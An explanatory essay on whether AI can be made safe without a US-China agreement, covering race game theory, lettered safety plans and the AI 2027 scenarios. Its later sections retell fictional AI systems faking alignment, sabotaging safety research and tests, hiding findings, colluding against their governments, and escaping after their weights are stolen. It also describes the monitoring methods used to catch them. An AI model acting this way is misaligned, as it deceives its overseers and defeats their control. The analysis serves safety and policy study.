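# AI futures in which safety is secured without international cooperation

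## The race problem and the paths that need no treaty

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build AI systems that outperform human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Many people who study AI safety fear that competition among the companies and between the two countries will push all of them to build such systems before anyone knows how to control them. They often propose an agreement under which rival states slow down together. Other writers look for safe futures that don't depend on one. The leading developer might be far enough ahead to stop and work on safety, or it might find safety methods that add so little burden that its rivals adopt them too. Customers and employees might reward the more careful company, or defensive technology might improve faster than the means of attack. Here, "without international cooperation" means only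 that rival states reach no agreement with each other, so these futures can still include national laws and deals among the companies of one country.

### Why competition might make AI less safe

The main worry is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Developers train modern systems rather than programming their goals directly, so they must infer those goals from how the systems behave. That inference is getting harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report*. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, regard loss of human control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. The race argument assumes only that there is a real chance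 of AI takeover, meaning that misaligned systems gain control that people cannot take back, and that this chance falls when developers spend more time on safety.

A race leaves developers little time for safety work, which also competes with capability work for engineers and compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI). The "alignment tax" is the extra time or money a safe system requires, or the performance it gives up, compared with an unsafe one. The pressure to avoid this tax is probably greatest during takeoff, the period when AI automates AI research and capability rises from expert level to far beyond it. A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's current capability. A lead of a few months ordinarily means a somewhat better product, but during takeoff it could mean a vast gap in capability, which raises both the prize for coming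 first and the fear of coming second. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post about a proposed US-China agreement, describes this fear in its usual political form, with analysts telling the American government that if it slows down alone, China will carry on and gain a dangerous strategic advantage.

A small example shows how two sides can both prefer caution and still race. The numbers are illustrative, and the scoring follows *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of AI arms races. Two countries, North and South, each have one AI project, and the projects are equally advanced. Whichever finishes first settles the outcome for both countries. A country scores 100 if its own project finishes first with a safe system, 20 if the other country's project does, and 0 if the first system is misaligned, whoever built it. Careful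 work always produces a safe system. Hasty work does so three times out of four, but it always finishes before careful work. If both projects work at the same pace, each is equally likely to finish first.

If both countries are careful, each gets 100 half the time and 20 half the time, an average of 60. If both hurry, accidents reduce that average by a quarter, to 45. If only one hurries, it gets three quarters of 100, or 75, and the careful one gets three quarters of 20, or 15. Each cell lists North's score first.

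| | South is careful | South hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **North is careful** | 60, 60 | 15, 75 |
| **North hurries** | 75, 15 | 45, 45 |

North does better by hurrying whether South is careful (75 against 60) or hurries (45 against 15). The same is true for South, so both hurry and get 45 each, although they would get 60 each if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone doesn't solve it, because even if North believes South's promise to be careful, North still prefers 75 to 60. That is why proposals for an agreement rely so heavily on inspection.

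The incentive to race also depends on how dangerous the players think haste is. Suppose both sides believed that hasty work went wrong half the time. Hurrying against a careful rival would then score 50, less than the 60 from mutual caution, so neither side would want to speed up first. But against a rival who was already hurrying, hurrying would still score 30 and caution only 10. Shared fear of misalignment therefore turns the dilemma into a problem of trust, which is easier to solve, though two sides that distrust each other can still end up racing.

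Real developers can adjust their speed repeatedly and by small amounts. Armstrong and colleagues describe how each team cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others, until no team gains by cutting further. In their model, the danger grows with the teams' enmity, meaning how much each minds another's success, and in most situations with the number of teams. It shrinks when skill matters more than risk-taking.

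### How each path changes the game

The bad result depends on four assumptions: leads are small, so a careful developer loses its place; safety takes time; rivals will not stop, because haste brings them no penalty short of disaster; and one side's disaster ruins both. On each path that needs no treaty, one of these assumptions is false, and redoing the calculation without it gives some idea of how much that helps.

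If North is so far ahead that it finishes first even at the careful pace, caution gives it 100 whatever South does, and haste gives it 75. North can then use its lead for safety work instead of further capability, and South comes closer without passing. This works if the lead, in months, is longer than the delay that safety requires. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that a group of forecasters published in August 2026, puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and from using algorithms that Americans discovered. So a lead may lengthen somewhat when the leader stops. However, the example makes this path look easier than it is, because it ends when the first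 project finishes. A real South would keep going and finish some months later, perhaps with a misaligned system, and the leader would need a way to deal with that.

Making careful work faster would change more. If it took no longer than hasty work, a careful North would finish first half the time even against a hasty South. Against a careful rival, North would score 60 by being careful and 47.5 by being hasty. Against a hasty rival, it would score 57.5 by being careful and 45 by being hasty. Caution would therefore be the better choice for both countries whatever the other did, and neither would have to trust the other. It is difficult to reduce the burden of safety that far. Part of the burden is the research needed to find a safe method, which a leader can do once and publish. The rest comes from using the method, which may mean slower systems or more monitoring. Every rival has to bear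 that part itself, so a published method will spread only as far as rivals are willing to do so.

The market might also penalize haste. The hope for a "race to the top" is that one company's safety practices push its rivals to match them, because customers, staff or regulators come to expect them. If haste carries a penalty of 20, a developer facing a careful rival now prefers caution, 60 to 55, but one facing a hasty rival still hurries, 25 to 15. Mutual caution and mutual haste can therefore both last once established, and only a penalty above 30 makes caution the better choice whatever the rival does. The AI Futures Project makes a similar observation about companies that voluntarily accept a limit on risk. If all of them trusted the same outside risk assessments, they could step down gradually together, as players sometimes do in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but any frontier company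 could defect and restart the race. Market pressure also depends on who the rival is. It affects two American companies that sell to the same customers but may have very little effect on a state-backed project abroad.

Defensive acceleration means developing protective technologies faster than those that help attackers, so that a country can survive a rival's recklessness. Suppose good defences raise the score after a disaster from 0 to 40. Mutual haste now yields 55 instead of 45, which is 5 points worse than mutual caution, where before it was 15 points worse. The race still goes on, however, and the temptation to join it grows, because haste against a careful rival now scores 85. Defences could also reduce the temptation by making a country less afraid of what a victorious rival would do to it. If losing to a safe rival were worth 60 instead of 20, and disaster still 0, mutual caution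 would score 80 and haste against a careful rival only 75. Which effect is larger depends on the defences. Barnett and Scher doubt that this approach can help much, since some technologies, including biological weapons, look much easier to use for attack than to defend against.

### Agreements, common rules and lone restraint

Discussions of slowing down often run together three arrangements that ask for very different things.

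An agreement between rival states binds both North and South. It is meant to overturn the assumption that rivals will not stop, and it needs verification because each side gains by cheating. Astral Codex Ten describes a plan in which the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side can audit. The paths considered here exclude all such agreements.

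A common rule sets the same limit for every developer it covers, by law or by agreement. Within a single country, it can end the race among domestic companies, since none loses ground to another by obeying. The AI Futures Project suggests, as one option, that American companies devote at least 70 percent of their compute to serving outside customers, which would leave less for building the next model. The US government could impose such a rule without foreign consent, but it would not bind China. The project estimates that slowing domestic development would gain about a year at most unless China also chose to regulate, compared with years and potentially decades from an international agreement.

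Restraint by a single actor binds nobody else. A company delays a release, or turns its compute over to safety research, and hopes to keep its lead. Much of today's restraint is of this kind. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025, and report that most risk management is still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to turn some practices into law. OpenAI, which would rather not be the only company to slow down, makes a case for common rules over lone restraint in its blueprint for a federal framework, arguing that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI rather than any one lab.

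The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) describes a summer in which a bipartisan US bill raised the possibility of government shutdowns of dangerous AI systems, leading scientists called for a new international body, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier". Pacing means deliberately advancing capability more slowly than one could, without necessarily stopping. The word doesn't specify who does this, so it is easy to confuse a government pacing its own companies, or a company pacing itself, with two states pacing each other.

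Coercion fits none of these arrangements neatly. Barnett and Scher describe a scenario in which countries hold back one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. This requires no agreement, so it counts as a path without cooperation, but Barnett and Scher rate its risk of war as high and consider it stable only while each country can monitor and sabotage the others' projects.

### Plans A to D

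The most common shorthand for these possibilities comes from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) ranks responses by the political will they need and the time for safety work it would allow.

- **Plan A** needs strong international cooperation. It gives about ten years for heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff.
- **Plan B** needs a committed US government but no agreement with rivals. The government secures a lead of one to three years and concentrates effort on safety during it.
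- **Plan C** needs a willing company. The leading developer has two to nine months over its competitors and uses them for work on misalignment. It aims for a quick and probably rough handoff, the point at which people let AI systems manage further AI development and its safety.
- **Plan D** needs hardly any institutional support. A small team inside an unwilling company gets a limited share of the compute, extracts what safety research it can from the company's AI systems, and prepares for a handoff that is at least plausibly safe.

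Greenblatt adds a Plan E for the case where almost nobody is making a dedicated effort and the main task is to create political will. He estimates the takeover risk under each plan and concludes, based on those risks and how likely each plan is, that most effort should go into Plans C and D. This makes the staff and leadership of AI companies especially important.

Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog, uses the same letters for the plans but concludes that the first priority should be to make an agreement possible, and the second to carry out all the plans better. His version of Plan B includes sabotage of projects that refuse to cooperate, such as Chinese ones, so the government widens its lead partly by force. In his Plan C, the somewhat concerned companies begin by gathering as much compute as they can and speeding up so that they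 have time to spend on alignment later, which makes them look, from outside, much like companies that are simply racing.

Writers use the labels slightly differently. Marsh calls Plan B "burn the lead", but *AI 2040*, a policy scenario that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, gives that name to Plan C. As Hamamoto (2026) explains in *What Is AI 2040?*, the scenario also splits Plan C in two. In plain C, the leading company slows down by itself for at least a month, with no domestic regulation. In C+, domestic regulation produces a slowdown of at least two months, without any sabotage of China.

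Greenblatt's lettered plans differ in how much time political will can provide, so they describe the path of a leader with time to spare better than they describe the others. Neither a race to the top nor defensive acceleration has its own plan. Both would work by changing what rivals want or what they can do to each other, and people could pursue either under Plan B, C or D.

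## The case that only an international agreement is enough

People who expect these paths to fail mostly accept that a lead or a cheap safety method would help, but they don't think it would help enough. The most detailed version of their case is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the US and Chinese governments carry out Plan A, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would go further and halt work on superintelligence until someone can show how to do it safely.

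### Why a few months may not be enough

Under Plan C, a slowdown can last no longer than the American lead. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, put that lead at about six months in an August 2026 Lawfare podcast, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040 Plan A*. He had explained why he thinks six months is too short in an 80,000 Hours interview the week before, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

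His main reason is that the worst failures might stay hidden. Engineers usually make a technology safe by using it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. An AI system that has the wrong goals and understands its situation could behave well until people can no longer stop it, so tests would give the developer no warning. Delays could also add up. Getting from today's AI to superintelligence may take several changes of method, each with many training runs, and the developer may sometimes have to stop and start again. Three restarts of three months each would take longer than the American lead. Safety measures that use extra compute would also make each run longer.

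Kokotajlo expects the problem to take more than a year, and he doubts that human researchers alone could solve it in ten. But he thinks that a huge number of trustworthy AI researchers, as good as human ones and a hundred times as fast, might solve it in a few years. This complicates his case, because six months at that speed is fifty years of thinking, so a leader that already had such researchers might do a lot with a short lead. But it would lack time to find out whether it could trust them, and time for experiments, which don't finish sooner just because the researchers think faster. How long all this would take is a matter of judgement, and Kokotajlo acknowledges a wide range of views.

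### What Plan A would add

Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, AI progress would continue, but the United States and China would set a ceiling on capability and raise it together until AI systems matched the best human experts in the mid-2030s. They would then pause for as long as alignment remained unsolved. During the pause, companies would put the expert-level systems to work on alignment inside guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries would monitor them. Safety at this stage would depend mainly on confinement, which might hold even if the systems were misaligned, though nobody involved expects it to hold against a superintelligence. Even with these measures, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent.

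The deal would also require "total research transparency". Developers would publish how they train their models and what goes on in their research data centres, but would keep private their customers' conversations and the models' weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. Outside scientists could then look for dangerous training methods, or for signs that a company had trained its chatbot to favour a political candidate. Because rivals could copy the published methods, several companies in several countries would reach the frontier. Kokotajlo wants frontier companies in more than one country because a government could nationalize every company on its own territory.

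A leader that uses its lead well doesn't solve this last problem, because it might build a superintelligence that follows orders perfectly and is controlled by a few people. Part of the case for an agreement would therefore hold even if six months were plenty of time for alignment. But that part is about who holds power, so a reader who cares mainly about AI takeover could set it aside.

### How each side would check the other

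Plan A's inspections depend on knowing where the chips are. Astral Codex Ten notes that only a few firms design or make advanced AI chips, and that most existing chips sit in enormous data centres that are hard to hide. Sales records could lead inspectors to most of the others. Plan A estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips.

Kokotajlo describes two kinds of data centre. Companies would do research and training only at sites where inspectors from both countries, and perhaps from Singapore or Switzerland, recorded and published all activity. Other sites would run finished models for customers. The connections between chips there would be too slow for efficient training, so inspectors would not need to examine customers' data. He expects the first monitoring equipment to cost less than ten billion dollars and to add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price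 of each new data centre.

A country could still hide the remaining 1.5 percent of chips. The paper calculates that a secret project with those chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The deal would therefore be useful only for a limited time. Better chips and algorithms could shorten that time, since a small, easily hidden computer might one day be enough to train a dangerous system.

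The legal data centres would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous, because after years of construction both countries would race with far more compute than they had at the start. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the compute makes AI research about three times as fast, and that a hundred times the compute makes it ten times as fast, so a step that would have taken a year would take about five weeks. The authors therefore want kill switches that would let either country destroy the other's new data centres. As a cruder safeguard, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could easily seize the other's.

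Much of the equipment needed to verify an agreement doesn't exist yet. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, concludes that governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They haven't so far. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that the AI 2040 scenario's own assessment lists core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring as behind schedule or not yet begun.

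### The case for stopping altogether

MIRI's researchers think that Plan A still allows too much AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can reliably read a trained system's goals from its weights or correct them by hand. Developers still can't prevent their models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in a task. Much harder problems will probably appear only in systems so powerful that people could not recover from a failure. If that is right, even a careful leading developer is building something it doesn't know how to control.

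Scher and colleagues also doubt that AI can do the alignment research. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones are more dangerous to create. A developer would need good evidence that its systems were already aligned, or that it could control them despite their misalignment. Plan A has the same weakness because it relies on AI to do the research, just as a lone leader would, though it gives developers more time to collect that evidence.

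Their draft agreement bans new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and requires official approval for those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The agreement also bans research into better training methods, because the computation needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 (3¹⁰) in ten years, so a limit on computation that was safe at first would eventually allow dangerous systems. Under Plan A, new methods would be published instead. The two groups disagree on this, but the AI Futures Project calls a full shutdown, its Plan S, a serious proposal that might be better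 than Plan A.

A halt would have to cover the whole world. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they would probably have a couple of years before another country caught up.

The failures of today's models are good evidence that current methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence that they would stay unreliable through a year of concentrated work with better tools. Scher and colleagues don't claim to be certain that they would. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and they grant that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. But if five years would help a lot, one or two would presumably help somewhat. Their position is therefore stronger as a view about how much risk anyone should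 accept than as proof that every shorter delay would fail.

### Why winning might not be worth it

In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call the reasoning behind such a project the Manhattan trap. They argue that if superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else, rivals have a strong reason to attack before the project succeeds, and that rushing to build it adds the risk of losing control of it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their conclusion as being that the race is a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for rational states.

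Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that the country that starts the race might lose it, and that the race could lead to war. Governments can't measure a rival's AI as easily as they can count its missiles, so each side might go to war expecting to win. A country might also fear that superintelligence would cancel its nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines or shooting down its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would preserve the deterrent, but a mistaken fear could still start a war. Rendall and colleagues don't conclude that only a treaty would be enough. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they recommend both unilateral and cooperative safety efforts by the United States.

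Roussel and colleagues ask whether states might stop out of self-interest. In their model, each of two states either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that ruins both. A safe win is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −C, and a safe loss is worth between 0 and 1, depending on how much the winner takes. The result also depends on how far ahead one state is and how uncertain both are about what it takes to build superintelligence.

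Suppose, as a simplified case, that the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and a state that races always beats one that pauses. If both pause, each wins half the time and scores 0.5 on average. A state that breaks the pause scores 0.85 − 0.15C, so breaking it raises the state's score only if C is below about 2.3. If the loser gets 0.3 instead of nothing, that threshold falls to about 1.3. As with North and South, enough fear of catastrophe could sustain mutual restraint but not end a race already under way.

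The full model only partly supports the case for a treaty. When both states fear catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does, and no treaty is needed. The temptation to race is greatest when the two are nearly level, which is where Plan A would put them, so the plan depends heavily on its inspections and kill switches. The model's results also depend on how dangerous leaders believe AI to be. Roussel and colleagues show that concern is rising, but they rely largely on polls and open letters, which are weak evidence about what leaders in Washington or Beijing would do.

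### What the case depends on

Arguing that only an international agreement would be enough is much harder than arguing that one would be best, because it requires ruling out every other path. The argument therefore depends on several premises about those paths.

- A lone leader fails if alignment takes longer than any lead it could get, if it won't spend that lead on safety, or if a reckless rival could still cause a catastrophe after the leader had built a safe system. Any one of these would do.
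- Safety methods fail to spread if careful work stays so slow or expensive that some rivals refuse it, and if neither customers nor regulators can change their minds.
- Defensive technology fails if it leaves even one catastrophic kind of attack unanswered. Scher and colleagues think this overwhelmingly likely. They add that attackers may have the advantage for a while even where defenders win in the end.
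- An agreement succeeds only if rival states can reach one, check it and keep it for long enough. If they can't, the argument shows that nothing is enough.

### Whether states would sign, and for how long

Friedman thinks Plan A fails on that last point, because countries that share a danger can still disagree about who gives up what. China would get American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Chinese leaders might understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI under the Party's control to foreign inspectors. An American president would need the cooperation of Congress, the courts and the data centres' private owners, and a formal treaty would need the Senate's consent.

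Kokotajlo agrees that the deal is unlikely but thinks its terms are negotiable. The United States would give up its lead in algorithms and keep its advantage in compute, and it could ask for more. He thinks China might agree if its leaders came to take loss of control seriously or concluded that they wouldn't catch up. His group has run about 100 war games, and in a minority of them the two countries agreed to shut AI down, usually after a system had gone rogue and it was too late. This is weak evidence, because the players may take the danger more seriously than real leaders do. But some people in the industry also want a deal. The think tank IFP reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends using the existing US-China dialogue on AI to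 prepare verification measures. Friedman also favours small steps, such as crisis hotlines and limited inspections of civilian data centres.

Even a signed deal might not last. Astral Codex Ten notes that the main US-Russian nuclear arms treaty expired in 2026, three years after its suspension, and that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. According to Friedman, the scenario's writers see a 48 percent chance that their agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were the same every year, the deal would have about an 82 percent chance of lasting three years, so even a fragile agreement would probably provide more time than a six-month lead. But Friedman warns that its end could be dangerous, because data centres designed to be easy to destroy would tempt each side to strike first or in response to a false alarm.

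In the scenario, almost nothing important happens before the deal with China. Kokotajlo has changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because domestic rules may be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. American companies would then slow down before China had agreed to anything.

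## The slowdown ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known story of a leading AI company slowing down before its rival has agreed to anything. It follows the leader, a fictional American company called OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, as AI takes over first AI research and then much of the economy. Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote the ending that seemed most plausible to them, in which OpenBrain races ahead and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. They then returned to the branching point and wrote what they thought would most likely leave humans in control. They had picked 2027 as the most likely year for human-level AI, but their median forecasts were somewhat later, so the dates matter less than the order of events and the size of the gaps.

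### How OpenBrain finds out

By September 2027 OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. Running 300,000 copies of it, the company makes about a year of ordinary progress in algorithms every week. Agent-4 is also misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks, and the trainers could check its honesty only in a few areas, so it learned to look honest. Its goals are to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company.

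The evidence against Agent-4 is indirect. Researchers find that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some alignment tasks. Noise should make a system worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 was using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes, which are tools that read activity inside the network, also detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover in copies whose tasks give no reason for them. But probes raise false alarms, and the less worried staff argue that Agent-4 can't do much harm while an older system, Agent-3, monitors it.

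The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. The company's leaders are interested, but DeepCent is only two months behind. In October someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the government sets up a committee of officials and executives to oversee the company, and the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. In the racing ending, it votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

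### From Agent-4 to Safer-4

OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, forcing them to message each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, about five times the expertise it had before. They isolate copies of Agent-4 saved in different weeks and question each about the same research. Unable to coordinate their answers, the copies contradict one another. The researchers discover that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to interpret the inside of a neural network and had hidden this from them. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down only after this discovery.

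The replacement, Safer-1, is weaker by design. Agent-3 and Agent-4 reason in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that people can't read. Safer-1 has to reason in English, and its trainers avoid rewarding it for thoughts that look nice, because that could teach it to disguise them. It is still misaligned, since most of its training is the same as before, but people can see what it is planning. This transparency makes progress much slower. Safer-1 improves algorithms 20 times as fast as would happen without AI, down from 70 times with Agent-4. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention in a note that OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, because unassisted humans could no longer keep up.

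The researchers then use Safer-1 as a test bed. They change the training, read the resulting model's reasoning to see which goals it has picked up, and try again. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned, readable and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. Safer-3 has a more powerful design that Safer-2 can read but people can't. Safer-3 designs Safer-4, a superintelligence, which arrives in April. AI systems have written most of the tests and most of the argument that Safer-4 is safe. Some alignment researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is so close.

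In the racing ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. The whole slowdown therefore delays it by about four months.

### What happens to the lead

OpenBrain has a lead of only two months to use up. The lead was about six months in mid-2026, but it shrank after Chinese spies stole the weights of an earlier system, Agent-2. The research speeds below show how many times faster each company improves its algorithms than it would without AI.

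| Date | OpenBrain | DeepCent | OpenBrain's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | 25 times; 20% of the world's AI compute | 10 times; 10% of compute | Two months |
| October 2027 | Falls from 70 to 20 times as Safer-1 replaces Agent-4 | Keeps going | Shrinking |
| December 2027 | 50% of compute | 10% of compute | None |
| February 2028 | 200 times, with Safer-3 | 150 times | Small, and growing |
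| April 2028 | Superintelligence, with Safer-4 | Close behind | Still small |

The lead is gone by December, before OpenBrain has an aligned system. OpenBrain recovers because the US government gets it more compute. In November the president invokes the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. He uses it to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sell OpenBrain most of their compute. The heads of those companies accept token payments and places in the new leadership instead of fighting this in court. Meanwhile the United States and China attack each other's computer systems, and the American attacks slow DeepCent by about 25 percent in December and 40 percent in February.

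In Greenblatt's terms, the story starts as Plan C, with a company using its own lead, and turns into a hurried Plan B once the government steps in. It also shows that measuring a lead in months can be misleading. DeepCent needed two months to catch up, but OpenBrain could let that happen because, with five times the compute, it could pull ahead again. A leader without that extra compute would have needed a lead of at least four months, which is the low end of the AI Futures Project's later estimate of the real American lead.

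OpenBrain's caution does little to make DeepCent careful. DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own system is misaligned too, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. It hopes for an alignment method that is quick and barely reduces performance. Hundreds of experts claim to have one, and DeepCent picks one that seems promising to everyone in the room, but it doesn't work.

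### Where the story stops being unilateral

In December 2027, the US and China are level. China wants a mutual slowdown and is considering war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. Engineers on both sides think verification could work, but neither government is convinced, and neither acts. In February, Safer-3 sets out three options for the president: hold back and let China win, race to overwhelm China, or make a deal. He chooses to race, and both countries begin building robot factories and new weapons.

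By June the Americans believe that DeepCent's latest system, DeepCent-2, is only pretending to be aligned. They offer to prove it if China lets them examine the weights, but Chinese leaders suspect a trick. China then runs American-designed tests in its own data centres. DeepCent-2 passes, though the Americans suspect it has sabotaged the tests.

In July DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, admits that it is misaligned and offers to sell out China. The two systems divide the resources of space, with most going to Safer-4 because it and the United States are stronger. To enforce the bargain they design a third system, Consensus-1. The two governments sign what looks like an ordinary peace treaty, under which they replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. Safer-4 tells the White House about the whole arrangement, while DeepCent-2 tells Chinese leaders only about the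 treaty. Two years later the AIs help overthrow the Chinese government, and a world government under obvious American control follows.

OpenBrain therefore makes its own AI safe without China's agreement, but it doesn't make China's AI safe, a problem that the example of North and South left out. The president chose to solve it by winning outright, which risked nuclear war. The treaty removes that risk, so safety in this ending depends partly on an agreement between rivals, though it involves little international cooperation. Plan A would use an agreement to gain time before anyone builds superintelligence. Here two superintelligences already exist and write the terms, and one of them deceives the government it is supposed to represent.

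### What has to go right

The slowdown ending depends on a long list of conditions.

- OpenBrain has to discover the problem in time. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it "very plausible" that Agent-4's scheming would go unnoticed. Agent-4 is already better than people at the relevant work, and they don't know how hard a real company would look.
- The warning has to reach people who will act on it. In the story this takes a leak, a public outcry and a narrow vote.
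- Agent-4 has to let people shut it down. It handles the company's cybersecurity and can guess what is coming, yet it doesn't try to escape.
- OpenBrain needs a lead to spend, and then more compute when the lead runs out. The second part depends on a willing president and on rival executives who don't sue.
- The technical work has to succeed within a few months. English reasoning has to reveal what a system is really thinking, the researchers have to find a training method that instils the right goals, and each system has to be able to judge a more capable successor. If one of those judgements is wrong, nobody may be able to tell by the time Safer-4 arrives.
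- China must not pull ahead or go to war while the two sides are level. Later, its misaligned AI has to prefer a bargain to a fight.
- The people who control OpenBrain must not use it to seize power. Some of them think about it. They hold back partly because they don't trust one another, and partly because readable AI reasoning makes secret loyalties hard to hide.

If each of these seven conditions had a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, all seven would hold about 8 percent of the time. That figure is only an illustration, and it is probably too low as an estimate of the chance that a lone slowdown could work. Any detailed story looks unlikely when the probabilities of its steps are multiplied, and a company that missed one chance might get another. OpenBrain could have caught Agent-4 a month later, for example, or found a different way to make its successor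 safe. But some of the conditions have no obvious substitute, since a better training method for Safer-2 would not have brought Agent-4 back if it had escaped.

### What the authors endorse

*AI 2027* states in two notes, one at the branching point and one at the end, that the slowdown ending is a forecast and not a recommendation. It endorses the committee's choice to slow down over the choice to race, but it doesn't endorse many of the later decisions, and it calls the story's assumptions about technical alignment optimistic. It describes the ending as a best guess about how people could "successfully muddle through", with luck, rude awakenings and virtuous people winning power struggles.

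They also think Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like it, and they invite the companies to publish their own scenarios. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo summed up the companies' plan as building superintelligence before China does and then using it to beat China. That is a critic's account of what the companies say in private, and the companies might describe their plans differently.

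The group recommends Plan A instead, and the four-month delay in the slowdown ending is very short compared with that plan's ten years. Its other objection is that, after the slowdown, a committee of perhaps ten to twenty executives and officials controls the most powerful technology in the world. *AI 2027* leaves open whether the committee ever gives up that control. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a later interview with Kokotajlo, describe the scenario's outcomes more bluntly as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, which places even the hopeful ending among the bad ones.

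### When the race is closer and the AI resists

Kokotajlo has since conceded that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" in the slowdown ending, and that this is a flaw. Because Agent-4 runs the company's network security, it is not very convincing to defend the ending by supposing that Agent-4 is brilliant at research but poor at politics, or that the committee acts before it can react. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) retells the story with an Agent-4 that fights back. It also gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind, while China starts about six months behind.

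OpenBrain's rivals are so close that it has almost no lead to give up, and it doesn't slow down voluntarily. It devotes 3 percent of its compute to safety. Elaris devotes 7 percent, and NeuroMorph raises its share from 4 to 9 percent after one of its systems causes the deaths of four hospital patients. Elaris delays using neuralese so that it can monitor its systems. Later, it draws on NeuroMorph's research to build Elara-3, a mostly aligned neuralese system.

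Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its disloyalty, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of its weights and hides the theft. In China, the copy allies with DeepCent's system, which is also misaligned. When the memo leaks in October, the president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has already altered its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3. The president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down anyway, because it is more likely than not to be misaligned.

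In the original story that decision removes the immediate danger, but here it comes too late because the stolen copy has helped DeepCent overtake the United States and Agent-4 has escaped to computers around the world. In November Agent-4 publishes its own weights and offers its services to dozens of governments, telling them that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. More than a dozen countries start using it. The US government moves most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris and narrowly regains the lead, but by then Agent-4 and its Chinese ally have access to weapons in several countries and are working on biological ones.

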